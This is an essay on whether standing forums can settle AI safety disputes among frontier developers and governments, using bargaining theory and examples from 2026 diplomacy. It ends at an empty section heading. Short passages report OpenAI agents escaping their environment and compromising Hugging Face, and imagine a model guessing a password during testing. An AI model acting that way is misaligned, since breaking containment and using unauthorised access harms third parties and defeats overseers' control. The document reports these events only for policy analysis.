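# Standing forums for negotiating AI safety among developers and states

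## What a standing forum is and what it would have to settle

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways their makers never intended. A fairly small group of parties makes most of the important decisions about it. Some are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and a handful of others, several of them Chinese. The rest are governments, above all those of the United States and China. These parties disagree about how to test models, how fast to build them and who should have them, and some now meet regularly to discuss these questions. Whether permanent meetings can produce settlements before a disaster forces one is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a forum and a settlement.

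A standing forum is a body or recurring meeting that continues between disputes, with known members and a procedure for raising issues. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, know before a dispute starts who will take part and how to put a complaint on the agenda.

A one-off summit provides no process for continuing the talks. When American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024, Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the real test would be whether they continued, according to the newsletter item *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, counts more than two years without another official AI dialogue between the two countries. Similarly, a signed list of principles provides no way to address new disagreements. One such list is the ten "Dumfries House Principles", which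 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed in December 2026, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

An ad hoc treaty conference is not a standing forum, because states convene it to write one text and it dissolves once they adopt the text or give up. The treaty may create a regular meeting of its parties, though, and that meeting is a standing forum. A crisis hotline does last, but states don't use it to negotiate. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments also need a habit of talking.

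It is not always clear whether a forum is standing, or whether it negotiates. All 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and they will meet again in New York in May 2027. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the dialogue has no mandate after that, so it recurs but is not yet permanent. A forum can also meet for years without bargaining over anything. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, distinguishes dialogue from negotiation and advises keeping bargaining to a minimum. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past US-China efforts turned into airings of grievances.

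### Four jobs

Members can use a forum to write rules, interpret them, settle disputes and share warnings. A forum that is good at one of these jobs may be useless at another.

According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Developing standards means writing rules, but somebody also has to interpret them, preferably in the same way for all six companies. For example, one of the accord's commitments is that models should not hack or access technical systems unintentionally. If a model under test guesses the password of a machine that an engineer forgot to isolate, somebody has to decide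 whether the company broke that commitment.

Settling disputes is harder, because when one company accuses another of a breach and the other denies it, the loser has to accept the decision. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore interpret the same promise differently and both pass their audits.

Passing warnings requires the least agreement, since both sides only have to agree to take each other's calls. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts and found that incident reporting, training and shared vocabularies of risk looked most feasible in the near future, because they don't require anyone to reveal sensitive technical details. The same experts trusted companies less than any other kind of participant, which matters for any forum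 that includes companies.

### Five disputes

A standing forum would have to settle who may test a model before its release. In the United States such testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it announced the latest of them in May 2026, News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release and states that it does not establish licensing, Tanner and colleagues write. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants officials to have the power to block a model they judge unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). By contrast,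 Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to mandate requirements.

Other companies want less government involvement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). The White House had earlier drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 2026). The dispute is therefore among companies as well as between companies and governments, and, oddly, one developer is asking the state to take power that it has so far declined.

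The forum would also have to settle which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, since nobody proposes to treat a homework helper like a system that can break into power stations. The US government has a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The three companies behind the planned authority would draw up their own benchmarks. Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download and modify) would probably escape the first round, 李 reports, though some people in the industry fear that the standards will keep smaller competitors out. Each company has an obvious reason to want the threshold just above its own best model, or just below a rival's. The dispute is mostly between companies, though governments may set competing thresholds.

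A standing forum would have to settle which incidents developers must disclose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its frontier work in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, but the federal bills on the subject have not passed, as Tam sets out in *United States*. Lawmakers want reports, but developers may worry that disclosure would lead to lawsuits, embarrass them and show attackers their vulnerabilities.

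States face the same problem with each other, and military secrecy makes it harder. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the US and China to be able to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. But as of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

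The heads of the leading American developers have moved closer to each other than to their government on how fast to develop AI. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability gains enough for safety work to catch up. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected the idea, and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's development.

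The companies could still disagree over the details. In November Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. Amodei also insists that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That condition ties the dispute between companies and states to one between the United States and China.

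Of the five issues, access to chips and models is the most clearly a matter between states. According to the UN scientific panel, the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. The US government wants to keep its lead. On 16 November 2026 it issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Many other governments mainly want help catching up. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group that ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Companies are divided on this issue too. Amodei supports chip controls on China, while chipmakers want more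 customers.

This last dispute affects the other four. Kimmel notes that Chinese state media accuse the United States of confusing AI safety with a blockade. A request to slow down sounds different when it comes from the country that controls the chips.

### The test of pre-crisis settlement

A pre-crisis settlement has four parts:

1. A named disagreement. The parties hold stated positions that cannot both prevail.
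2. Agreed terms. An outsider could tell whether someone had broken them.
3. Changed conduct. At least one party does something it would not otherwise have done.
4. No large harm first. The parties settle before a disaster, not because of one.

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, sit on a committee that meets every month. Alder wants sixty days of outside testing for any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. Birch plans to release such a model on 1 March, needs the revenue, and has allowed ten days for testing. In January they agree on thirty days of testing at a laboratory both accept, and Alder lends Birch its testing tools. Birch releases the model on 21 March.

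The January deal would not count as a success for the forum if any of three details were different. If the parties had agreed only that "robust testing is essential", there would be no terms to break. If Birch had been planning thirty days all along, the agreement would not have changed its conduct. And if a Birch model had shut down a hospital network in December, the deal might still be excellent, but the forum would not deserve the credit for it.

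Changed conduct is the hardest part to establish, because it depends on what a party would have done otherwise. A postponed release or a cancelled training run is decent evidence, but a company's assurance that it takes the matter seriously is not. "Large harm" also needs a threshold. A workable though somewhat arbitrary one is loss of life, or damage wide enough that governments treat it as an emergency. The Hugging Face breach alarmed many people but falls short of that, so deals made after it can still pass, though a scare helped bring them about. A lower threshold would rule out much of the diplomacy of autumn 2026.

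A communiqué, the joint statement that closes a meeting, is not enough by itself. It is easy to sign, and drafters can get both signatures by leaving out the disagreement. The American and Chinese announcements of the September channel are an example. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the American one has a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" where the Chinese one has an "AI Dialogue", even though the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither text names a dispute or commits anyone to build, delay or stop anything beyond the talks and the channel.

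Later work can add detail to a communiqué. The White House accord began as a single page that Trump called "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the six companies set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but it won't be clear until the dates pass whether they change what any company does. A company that already had an external auditor will have conceded nothing by meeting that deadline.

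### The forums that exist

The main AI forums as of December 2026 are below. Some are standing forums in the full sense and others only might become so.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | States the host invites, plus companies | Each state signs or declines | Non-binding declarations |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states; others take part | Discussion, no binding votes | None over members |
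| World AI Cooperation Organization (China-led) | 29 founding signatories | Unclear | Still being set up |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Consensus | Non-binding declarations |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 leaders, UN officials and executives | Unclear | Advisory |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Both must agree | Exchange of views; warnings |
| White House accord meetings | Six companies, with US officials | Each company commits itself | No legal force |
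| Frontier Model Forum | Leading developers | Unclear | Research and shared practice |
| International network of AI testing institutes | Government institutes | Unclear | Shared testing methods |

Many entries in the decisions column are blank. Most of these bodies have not yet had to decide anything that a member badly wanted to stop. None has a publicly known procedure for settling disputes between members, which is mostly what the test above is about.

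### What the different kinds of evidence can show

AI has so little record of its own that much of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties divide gains, can show why a permanent forum would help under stated assumptions, and why it might instead encourage everyone to hold out for better terms. It cannot establish whether Beijing or OpenAI fits those assumptions. Written rules on voting and exit show what members are allowed to do, which often differs from what they actually do.

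Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because the experimenter can change one rule and keep the rest fixed. But the subjects are often students playing for small sums, and none of them risks losing a company or a war. Simulations with real officials are more realistic but expensive, so organisers run them a few times at most. They can learn what might go wrong, but not how often it would.

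Permanent bodies in other fields, such as trade or nuclear safety, have dealt with real stakes over decades, but their records are hard to judge. States tend to build forums where they already partly agree, so a good record may reflect an easy problem. It is also hard to tell whether a forum averted a disaster or none was coming.

The AI talks are the most relevant evidence but also the most limited. The White House accord is less than ten weeks old, and much of the information about it comes from people who benefit from appearing cooperative. The lack of a clear settlement from any of these forums by December 2026 would be only weak evidence against them. A documented concession would be stronger evidence in their favor, particularly if a company delayed a release or a government gave up an advantage.

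## When permanence helps agreement and when it delays it, in bargaining theory

Bargaining theory starts from what each party would get without a deal. No party will accept less than that, so the parties can agree only if some terms would leave all of them better off than no deal would. Those terms make up the bargaining range.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) imagines two sides that can either divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so each expects $50 minus $20, or $30. Neither will settle for less than $30, and both prefer any split that gives each side more than that to fighting. Such splits exist because fighting would waste $40.

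Companies that compete without fighting can be in the same position. If two frontier developers would both lose something by rushing out untested models, some testing agreement is better for both than the rush. But both have to believe this. When each side in the $100 example is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 gives both $80. A company that tells its investors it will win the AI race, and believes it, may think there is no bargaining range when there is one.

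Talking doesn't always correct this optimism, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan had better forces than most Russians thought. Fearon points out that the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and that Japan could have ruined its war plan by explaining it. A developer that wanted to prove its technical lead would have a similar problem, since the most convincing evidence is often the trade secret behind that lead.

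### Why a permanent forum should help

The economist Ronald Coase argued that, under some conditions, people can reach a deal that benefits everyone without an institution. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its clothes indoors. The laundry can pay the factory $15,000 to stop, and both are better off without a regulator.

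Keohane uses this example in *After Hegemony* (1984) to show what states lack when they bargain. Coase assumed clear legal liability, full information and costless bargaining, and world politics has none of them. Keohane argues for permanent institutions because they supply some of what is missing.

Standing forums reduce transaction costs, the time and effort it takes to arrange a deal. The members already have a meeting place, a staff and a procedure, so each additional issue takes less work than the one before. Members can also trade concessions across issues more easily when the same officials handle several of them.

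Institutions also give their members better information about each other. Keohane compares diplomacy to the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and offer less for all of them, so the owners of good cars don't sell. A developer with careful safety practices has the same problem if rivals can't tell it from a careless one. Officials who meet every month get a better idea of who means what they say. Keohane thinks open governments have an advantage because outsiders can judge how committed they are. A secretive government or company should expect others to discount its promises.

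Finally, a permanent institution makes reputation matter more. A party that breaks its word on one issue will get worse terms on the next, if there is one and the other parties noticed the breach.

Better information does not always lead to agreement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims and learning that no concession it could accept would satisfy Germany. Frank talks can therefore reveal that no deal is possible. Keohane also admits that explaining institutions by their usefulness is risky, since people may have created them for other reasons and a different arrangement might have worked as well.

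### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose two developers have agreed to test their models for thirty days, but each can secretly skip the tests. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a developer gets T = 5 if it cheats while the other complies, R = 3 if both comply, P = 1 if both cheat, and less than 1 if it complies while the other cheats. If they play only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

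Repetition can change that. Suppose each developer complies until the other cheats, then never complies again. The discount factor, δ, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. δ can reflect impatience and the chance that there won't be a next round.

Complying forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + ..., which adds up to R/(1−δ). Cheating brings T once and P ever after, or T + δP/(1−δ). Complying is at least as good when

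R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying by (1−δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With these payoffs the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.3, complying is worth about 4.3 and cheating 5.4, so the agreement collapses.

A standing forum can help by making the next round more certain, which raises δ, and by helping members catch cheats sooner. If a cheat gets T for k rounds before anyone notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). With monthly rounds and a year's delay in detection, δ has to be at least 0.94 a month, instead of the 0.5 needed when cheating is caught after one round.

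Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a similar condition in continuous time and finds the pattern in the Cold War. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and serious bargaining over missile numbers began only once satellites could count them. Fearon argues that parties who expect a deal to be unenforceable either don't bargain or sign something vague. This could explain the vague AI communiqués of autumn 2026, although two governments that had only just resumed talking might have produced the same texts even if they had expected a deal to be enforceable.

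### The reward for holding out

The calculation so far assumes only one possible agreement, which the parties either keep or break. In practice they must choose among several, and they disagree about which is best. Fearon's main argument is that a long horizon makes a deal enforceable but also makes it worthwhile to hold out for a better one.

Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers who bargained over testing, prefer different standards. Alder's is worth 6 a year to Alder and 4 to Birch, while Birch's is worth 4 to Alder and 6 to Birch. Without a deal, both get 0. Cheating on either standard brings the cheater 7 for one year and nothing afterwards. The side receiving 4 will then comply if δ is at least (7−4)/(7−0), or about 0.43, so either deal would hold at the two values of δ below.

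The better deal gives a party an extra 2 every year, or 2/(1−δ) in total. A party that holds out for a year loses the 4 it could have had by giving in.

| | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra value of the better deal, starting now | 40 | 4 |
| The same prize won a year from now | 38 | 2 |
| Cost of waiting a year | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of the rival conceding that justifies the wait | About 11% | None is high enough |

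An impatient Alder would accept Birch's standard today. A patient Alder would wait if it saw even an 11% chance of Birch giving in within the year. If it were certain that Birch would give in eventually, it could wait seven years and still do better than by accepting today. Birch can make the same calculation, so both may wait.

In Fearon's model, each side concedes at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. With these payoffs, the average delay is almost five years at δ = 0.95 and about four months at δ = 0.5, if neither side concedes at the start.

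Long delays aren't inevitable. If each side loses five times as much per year without a deal as the better terms would add, and both discount the future by 10% a year, Fearon calculates that they settle within a year about 63% of the time. The model's other solutions bring quicker agreement.

Fearon's best historical example is a memo by John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, from June 1955. Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". An American official who expects chip controls to weaken China over time has the same reason to wait. But Matthew Evangelista, whose history of the talks Fearon draws on, concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get. If so, there was no bargaining range, and the officials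 were not holding out for better terms.

A standing forum has difficulty setting deadlines that speed up agreement, because everyone knows it can meet again next month. In the trade talks that ended in 1967, the negotiators' own deadlines achieved little, and the main concessions came just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out.

Permanence can also discourage delay. Members of a group can threaten to make a deal without a holdout, though the threat is weak if the deal needs that party. A public breakdown embarrasses whoever seems to have caused it, more so if it endangers an institution that people value. Past settlements can suggest an obvious compromise for the next dispute. Fearon lists these effects but doesn't measure them against the incentive to wait, so the theory doesn't establish which is larger.

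Bargaining theory suggests keeping the stakes of each deal small, because members have less reason to fight over a testing standard that lasts one year than over a permanent one. The benefit shrinks if members expect the first standard to become the model for all later ones, which is quite likely in a forum where precedent carries weight.

### Offers and counteroffers

Alder and Birch had only two standards to choose from. If they could agree on a standard between the two, the delay might disappear. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. The player who receives a proposal either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next one.

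When both players discount the future, the solution takes two equations. Let x be the share the first player keeps when proposing, and y the share the second player keeps when proposing. The first player has to offer just enough to stop the second from waiting for its own turn, so 1−x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning, 1−y = δ₁x. Together they give

x = (1−δ₂)/(1−δ₁δ₂).

A patient proposer (δ₁ = 0.95) facing an impatient party (δ₂ = 0.80) gets a share of 0.20/0.24, or about 0.83. If the impatient party proposes instead, it gets only about 0.21. When both parties are patient (0.95), the proposer gets 0.05/0.0975, or about 0.51, so proposing first gives very little advantage.

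The players also agree at once. Each can work out what the other would accept, so the first offer succeeds and patience affects only the shares. Rubinstein found an even harsher result for players who lose a fixed amount each round instead of discounting future gains. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, it gets everything. A company that has to raise money soon would do badly in either version.

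Rubinstein's result challenges the argument about holding out, and Fearon concedes that allowing only two deals is probably the most restrictive assumption in the 1998 model. But the players in Rubinstein's model know exactly how patient each other are. When they are unsure, delay can return even if many different divisions are possible, because a party can show that it is patient by waiting.

It therefore matters whether an AI dispute can be divided into small units. Alder and Birch can compromise on the number of days of testing. The parties could also divide what looks more like a yes-or-no question, whether a government may block a model's release, for instance by letting officials delay a release for a limited time. A forum that turns yes-or-no questions into quantities should have fewer standoffs.

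### When one side expects to pull ahead

Parties that know everything about each other and are bargaining over a divisible issue can still fail to agree if one of them will soon be strong enough to demand new terms. Fearon uses this commitment problem to explain why a declining state might start a war even if it doesn't expect an attack. It fears the peace it would have to accept later.

Powell gives a general condition. Let B be the total value the parties are dividing, and let M₁ and M₂ be what each could secure by abandoning the talks and using its power now. Bargaining breaks down when

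δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is how much the rising party's power grows in one period, and the right side is the surplus, the value the parties save by avoiding a fight.

Suppose Alder and Birch share a market worth 10 a year, or 100 in total at a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Either can start an all-out race that destroys a fifth of the value and gives the rest to the winner. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 from a race, and avoiding one leaves a surplus of 20 to divide. Next year a new data centre will raise Alder's chance to 90%. Alder will then expect 72 from a race and won't accept less in any deal.

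To stop Birch from racing today, Alder can offer all of this year's 10. From next year on it can credibly promise at most 28, which is worth 25.2 today. The total of 35.2 is less than the 40 Birch expects from racing, so Birch races. Alder may sincerely promise more than 28, but Birch has no reason to rely on that promise.

Alder and Birch cannot agree because Alder's chance rises too quickly. If the chance rose only to 80%, Alder could offer Birch 42.4, and they could agree. They could also agree if the chance rose to 90% in four equal yearly steps.

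The same reasoning applies to states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A steady lead of that size needn't prevent a deal, but an expected jump might, for example if one side thought its models would soon do most of the work of building their successors. That side would want to postpone the talks, and the other would doubt any promise made before the jump. Amodei suggests that developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. This would slow such jumps, which could make other agreements easier to keep.

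Regular meetings don't solve this problem by themselves. A forum helps if its members can slow the shift in power, or if the rising party can immediately hand over something it can't take back later.

### Before a crisis or after it

The case for negotiating early is that nobody yet knows who will lead. Suppose that under a proposed rule, the first developer to reach a dangerous capability must pause for two months. The leader loses 10 from the pause and the follower gains 14. If Alder and Birch each have an even chance of leading, each expects to gain 2 from the rule (half of 14 minus half of 10), so both should sign. Once Alder is clearly ahead, it expects to lose 10.

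This works only if the parties admit they don't know who will lead. If Alder and Birch are each 80% sure of leading, each expects to lose 5.2 under the rule, so both reject it, even though they can't both be right. Early talks therefore have the best chance among parties that are unsure whether they will win, and the heads of AI companies may not have much doubt.

The case for waiting is that nobody is sure how large the danger is. If a rule costs a developer 5 and prevents a disaster that would cost it 200, the developer should accept the rule if it thinks the chance of that disaster is above 2.5%. Before anything has gone wrong, reasonable people can put the chance at 1% or at 10%, and those who would bear the cost of the rule have a reason to prefer the lower number.

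This side has some historical support. Keohane notes that a sudden, severe crisis can spur governments to create an institution, as when oil-importing countries set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shock of the 1970s. Finke argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed strongly in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke makes the strong assumption that governments negotiating limits on AI would fear it about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

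The Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear war, so it also suggests a middle course. A near miss can show that the danger is real without destroying much or settling who will win. A small example came when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. But a scare fades quickly, and parties building a forum from nothing may still be arguing about membership when it does.

Keohane found that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, which favours setting up the forum early, when the stakes of joining are low, and giving it modest work such as sharing incident reports. The members could then try to settle the harder questions soon after a scare. Nothing in the theory guarantees that they would, and members who spend years on easy work might get used to it.

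### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

The repeated game has the same payoffs in every round, and a party that suffers from cheating can always retaliate in the next one. In AI, one breach might decide the contest. Fearon compares such cases to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation deters neither of them, however long they expect to live as neighbours, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. If a developer or state could gain a permanent lead by cheating once, meeting the condition δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) would not be enough to deter it.

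If the parties otherwise discount by 5% a year but see a 40% chance that someone will win the race outright within the year, δ falls from 0.95 to 0.57. In the testing example, which requires 0.5, that is enough to sustain the deal if the others detect cheating within a year, but not if detection takes two years. A short horizon also makes holding out less attractive, however. In the example of the two standards, the deals would hold with δ as low as 0.43, and nobody would wait a year if δ were below about 0.67. Between those values, the parties would agree without delay and keep the deal.

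Developers also earn more than zero without a deal, because they go on training and selling models while they talk. If Alder and Birch each earned 3 a year without an agreement, the conceding side would lose only 1 from a year's delay, and the average wait at δ = 0.95 would rise from almost five years to almost twenty. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) added this kind of ongoing competition to Rubinstein's model and found that it can then have several solutions, not only Rubinstein's prompt agreement.

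Most of these models have two players, each acting as a single decision-maker, while negotiations over AI would involve at least six large American developers, several Chinese ones and two governments with many agencies. Keohane cites work showing that with more than two parties, a better offer from outside may be able to break up any coalition, so that bargaining never settles. Reputation may also matter less than usual. Finke expects it to be the main reason for great powers to comply with a limit on AI, but notes that it matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

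The payoffs exclude everyone outside the negotiation. If an AI disaster would fall mostly on the public, two developers could agree on terms that suit them both without reducing the danger. Keohane warns that international institutions can benefit their members at the expense of outsiders, and gives cartels as an example. A forum of AI companies could similarly settle its disputes quickly by agreeing to do very little testing.

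## Why companies and states bargain differently

Frontier developers and governments differ in at least six ways that affect what they can concede and whether they keep their commitments. Bargaining theory, however, models both simply as players with payoffs and some degree of patience.

| | Frontier developers | States |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Profit and survival | Security, revenue, votes |
| Time horizon | Funding rounds, share prices | Elections, long rivalries |
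| Who must approve | Directors, investors, staff, cloud partners | Legislatures, ministries, voters or a ruling party |
| Without a deal | Can move, sell up or fall behind | Remain sovereign |
| Power to bind others | Contracts and example | Law, inside their own borders |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets, which a government can demand | State secrets, which no higher authority can demand |

### Money, votes and time

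A developer has to keep releasing models to keep earning. Anthropic made more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It has also promised to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for computing, whether or not it uses the machines, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's prospectus. A delay of a few months is therefore expensive even if no customer leaves.

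A government can do without a new model for a year, but its leaders face elections. At the 1978 Bonn summit, President Carter promised other leaders that he would lift controls on American oil prices. Putnam (1988) writes in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that Carter's closest political aides opposed the policy, and that the costly part came only after the 1980 election. Rivalries between states last much longer than a presidency. According to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026), Trump cites competition with China as a reason to reject a pause in AI development, and later presidents will probably hear the same argument.

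In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the more patient party gets the better deal. Governments usually seem more patient than companies, but a president six weeks before an election may be in more of a hurry than Anthropic, which had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

The aims of companies and states also overlap. In the Bonn deal, governments bargained over growth, oil and trade, so they too were seeking commercial gain. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a social mission. This allows them to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much. OpenAI has a similar structure and an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask to change the agreement if it hindered a stock market listing.

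Outsiders also have difficulty telling the two motives apart. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leader would make that request whether it feared an accident or wanted to stay ahead.

### Who has to say yes

Putnam describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at Level I, and each needs approval at home at Level II, perhaps from a legislature, or informally from ministries, unions or an army. The home side can only accept or reject the deal, because any amendment reopens the talks. A negotiator's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of deals their home side would accept, and an agreement has to fall within both negotiators' win-sets.

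Suppose Alder's directors and investors would accept any shared testing period of at least 30 days, and Birch's would accept anything up to 45. The two companies can settle between 30 and 45 days. If Birch then signs a cloud contract that makes delay more expensive, its directors may refuse anything above 35. The companies can still reach a deal, on better terms for Birch. But if Birch's directors refuse anything above 25, there is no deal. Weak support at home helps a negotiator unless it is so weak that no agreement is possible. In the Panama Canal talks, American negotiators strengthened their position by warning Panama that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

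A negotiator may also sincerely promise something and fail to deliver it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the trade talks that ended in 1967, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. Other parties often can't tell this from deliberate cheating, and a negotiator who never meant to comply has good reason to blame the legislature.

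Putnam intended the model to cover any two organisations, including a company and a trade union, and parts of it fit AI developers well. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he was chief executive again five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the company's own staff, none of whom had a formal vote. A safety agreement with a rival could fail in the same way if it threatened the value of staff shares, though the board was not making such a deal in this case.

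Amodei seems to have more room to negotiate. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders jointly control one share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of the seven directors. Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that, under company policy, the chief executive and another officer decide whether Anthropic has assessed a model's risks well enough to proceed. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. By Putnam's logic, a chief executive with this much control can make agreements more easily, but can't plausibly tell other negotiators that shareholders would block a deal.

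Putnam's model fits companies less well in two respects. First, investors who dislike a safety deal can sell their shares and engineers can join a competitor, whereas a senator who dislikes a treaty votes against it. Second, Putnam assumes that a negotiator's counterparts are not also its constituents, but Google is Anthropic's shareholder, supplier, reseller and competitor. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Google could therefore put commercial pressure on Anthropic over an issue the two were negotiating in a forum.

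Bonn also suggests how a forum can get concessions from companies and states. In Germany, Japan and the United States, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but it won only with the help of foreign pressure. A company's safety team that wants more testing could similarly use a forum's request to argue against the sales team. If nobody inside the company or government wants the concession, outside pressure probably won't be enough.

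Companies can concede much faster than states. When Amodei offered in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Carter took until April 1979 to act on the Bonn promise, and American oil prices were not due to reach world levels until October 1981. *The ratification premium*, a study of arms control, notes that leaders can sometimes get round domestic opposition by making deals with other elites. Those deals also take time. However, a chief executive can usually withdraw a promise as quickly as he made it.

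### Treaties, laws and orders

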